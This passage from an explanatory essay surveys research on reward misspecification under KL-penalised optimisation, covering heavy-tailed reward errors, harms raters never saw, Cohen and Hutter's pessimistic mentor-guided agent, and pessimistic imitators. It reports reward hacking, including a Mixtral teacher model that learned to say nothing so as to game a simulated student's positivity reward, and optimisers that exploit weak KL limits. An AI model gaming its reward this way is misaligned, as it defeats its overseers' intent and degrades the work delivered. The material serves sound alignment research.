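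The χ² divergence rises because it squares the probability ratio before averaging over the reference model's responses. But it isn't a complete defense. If q were t^(−1.5), the error would have infinite variance, and the χ² divergence would be only 0.1 at t = 1 million and would keep falling as t grew. Huang and colleagues' guarantee also fails in that case, because ε² is infinite. A strict cap on probability ratios still limits the average error if the average error under the reference model is finite.

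Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high true value. The two open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text found one response about 2 points above average, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

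Capping the rewards also prevents the problem, but it can hide real extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both fell below the cap.

### Harms missing from the comparisons

The overrated answers and Kwa's extreme errors both involve responses that are rare under the reference model and that the optimizer favors because they score highly. A harm that the raters never saw can instead come from a common response with an ordinary score.

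Suppose 30% of the reference model's responses include a popular piece of medical advice. Raters like it, so these responses score 1.2 and the others score 1. Once in 5,000 uses, the advice causes an injury severe enough to lower the advice's true average reward to −1, but none had occurred when the raters made their choices. Best-of-16 would select the advice 99.7% of the time. Optimizing with the χ² penalty at β = 0.2 would still raise its use from 30% to 51%.

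The other methods wouldn't identify the problem either. The advice is typical, so its caution score is low. PET can't lower the advice's reward much without contradicting the raters, and the members of an ensemble would probably agree on it, as with action A. Huang and colleagues' theorem still holds, but ε² must include the missing harm, which brings it to about 1.5. The guarantee is then useless, and nobody could calculate ε² from the raters' choices.

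Comparisons also give little information about the size of a harm that raters do recognize. Under the usual formula, a response 5 points worse loses 99.3% of comparisons, and one 10 points worse loses 99.995%. This is one reason Xu and colleagues' bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where rewards lie between −R and R. The factor is 14 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5.

### A pessimist with a mentor

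Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address harms that nobody has recorded or even described. They define an idealized agent that keeps a probability for every world model in a very large class and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a trusted person. At each step, it does the following:

1. Keep the most probable world models until their combined probability exceeds a set share b.
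2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models.
3. Pick a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate how well the mentor would do.
4. Let the mentor act if that value exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the pessimistic policy.

Suppose three world models have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. With b at 95%, the agent keeps the first two. If a new plan is worth 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second, while a familiar plan is worth 0.6 in both, the agent prefers the familiar one.

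Their safety theorem relies on a model that past data can't refute. For any event E that hasn't happened, consider a world that is identical to the real one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. This model predicts all the data so far as well as the truth does. If the agent keeps it, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

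1 − (1 − b) / (c w)

where w is the true world's initial probability and c is the ratio of the altered model's initial probability to w. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires b to be 99.99999%.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite this extreme caution, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking for help falls to zero. But nobody can run the agent with a realistic class of world models. The theorem about unprecedented events also defines an event by the history so far and the action just taken. If the mentor has already used action A 200 times, using it again isn't unprecedented, so the theorem doesn't rule out a random loss afterwards.

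### Staying close to an imitator

The KL penalty has a related weakness when the reference model is only an imitation of people whom developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy can have a small KL divergence from the imitator but an infinite one from the people. If people never take some action but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

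Their main theorem applies the altered-world argument to people's behavior. For every model of how people act, there is a slightly more complicated one that makes the same predictions until some new event E, then predicts reward-maximizing actions. If describing this change takes 20 extra bits, a Bayesian imitator that favors simple explanations gives the altered model about a millionth of the original's weight. An optimizer can wait for E and then follow the altered model, which adds at most about 14 nats to its total KL divergence from the imitator. More training data doesn't help until it includes E, and simple new events keep occurring.

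Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, with a limit of 10 or 20 on the total KL divergence per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because empty replies from the student counted as neutral and avoided negative ones. A limit of 10 should allow a behavior that the reference model produces about once in 22,000 conversations, but they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to the trained model's 85% of the time when the limit was 10 and 89% of the time when it was 20.

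They propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of people gives it:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the people it imitates do. A KL limit relative to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one relative to the people. The limit prevents behavior that people would never choose, but it still permits an action that they often take without knowing it is dangerous.

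Nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes could happen unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.
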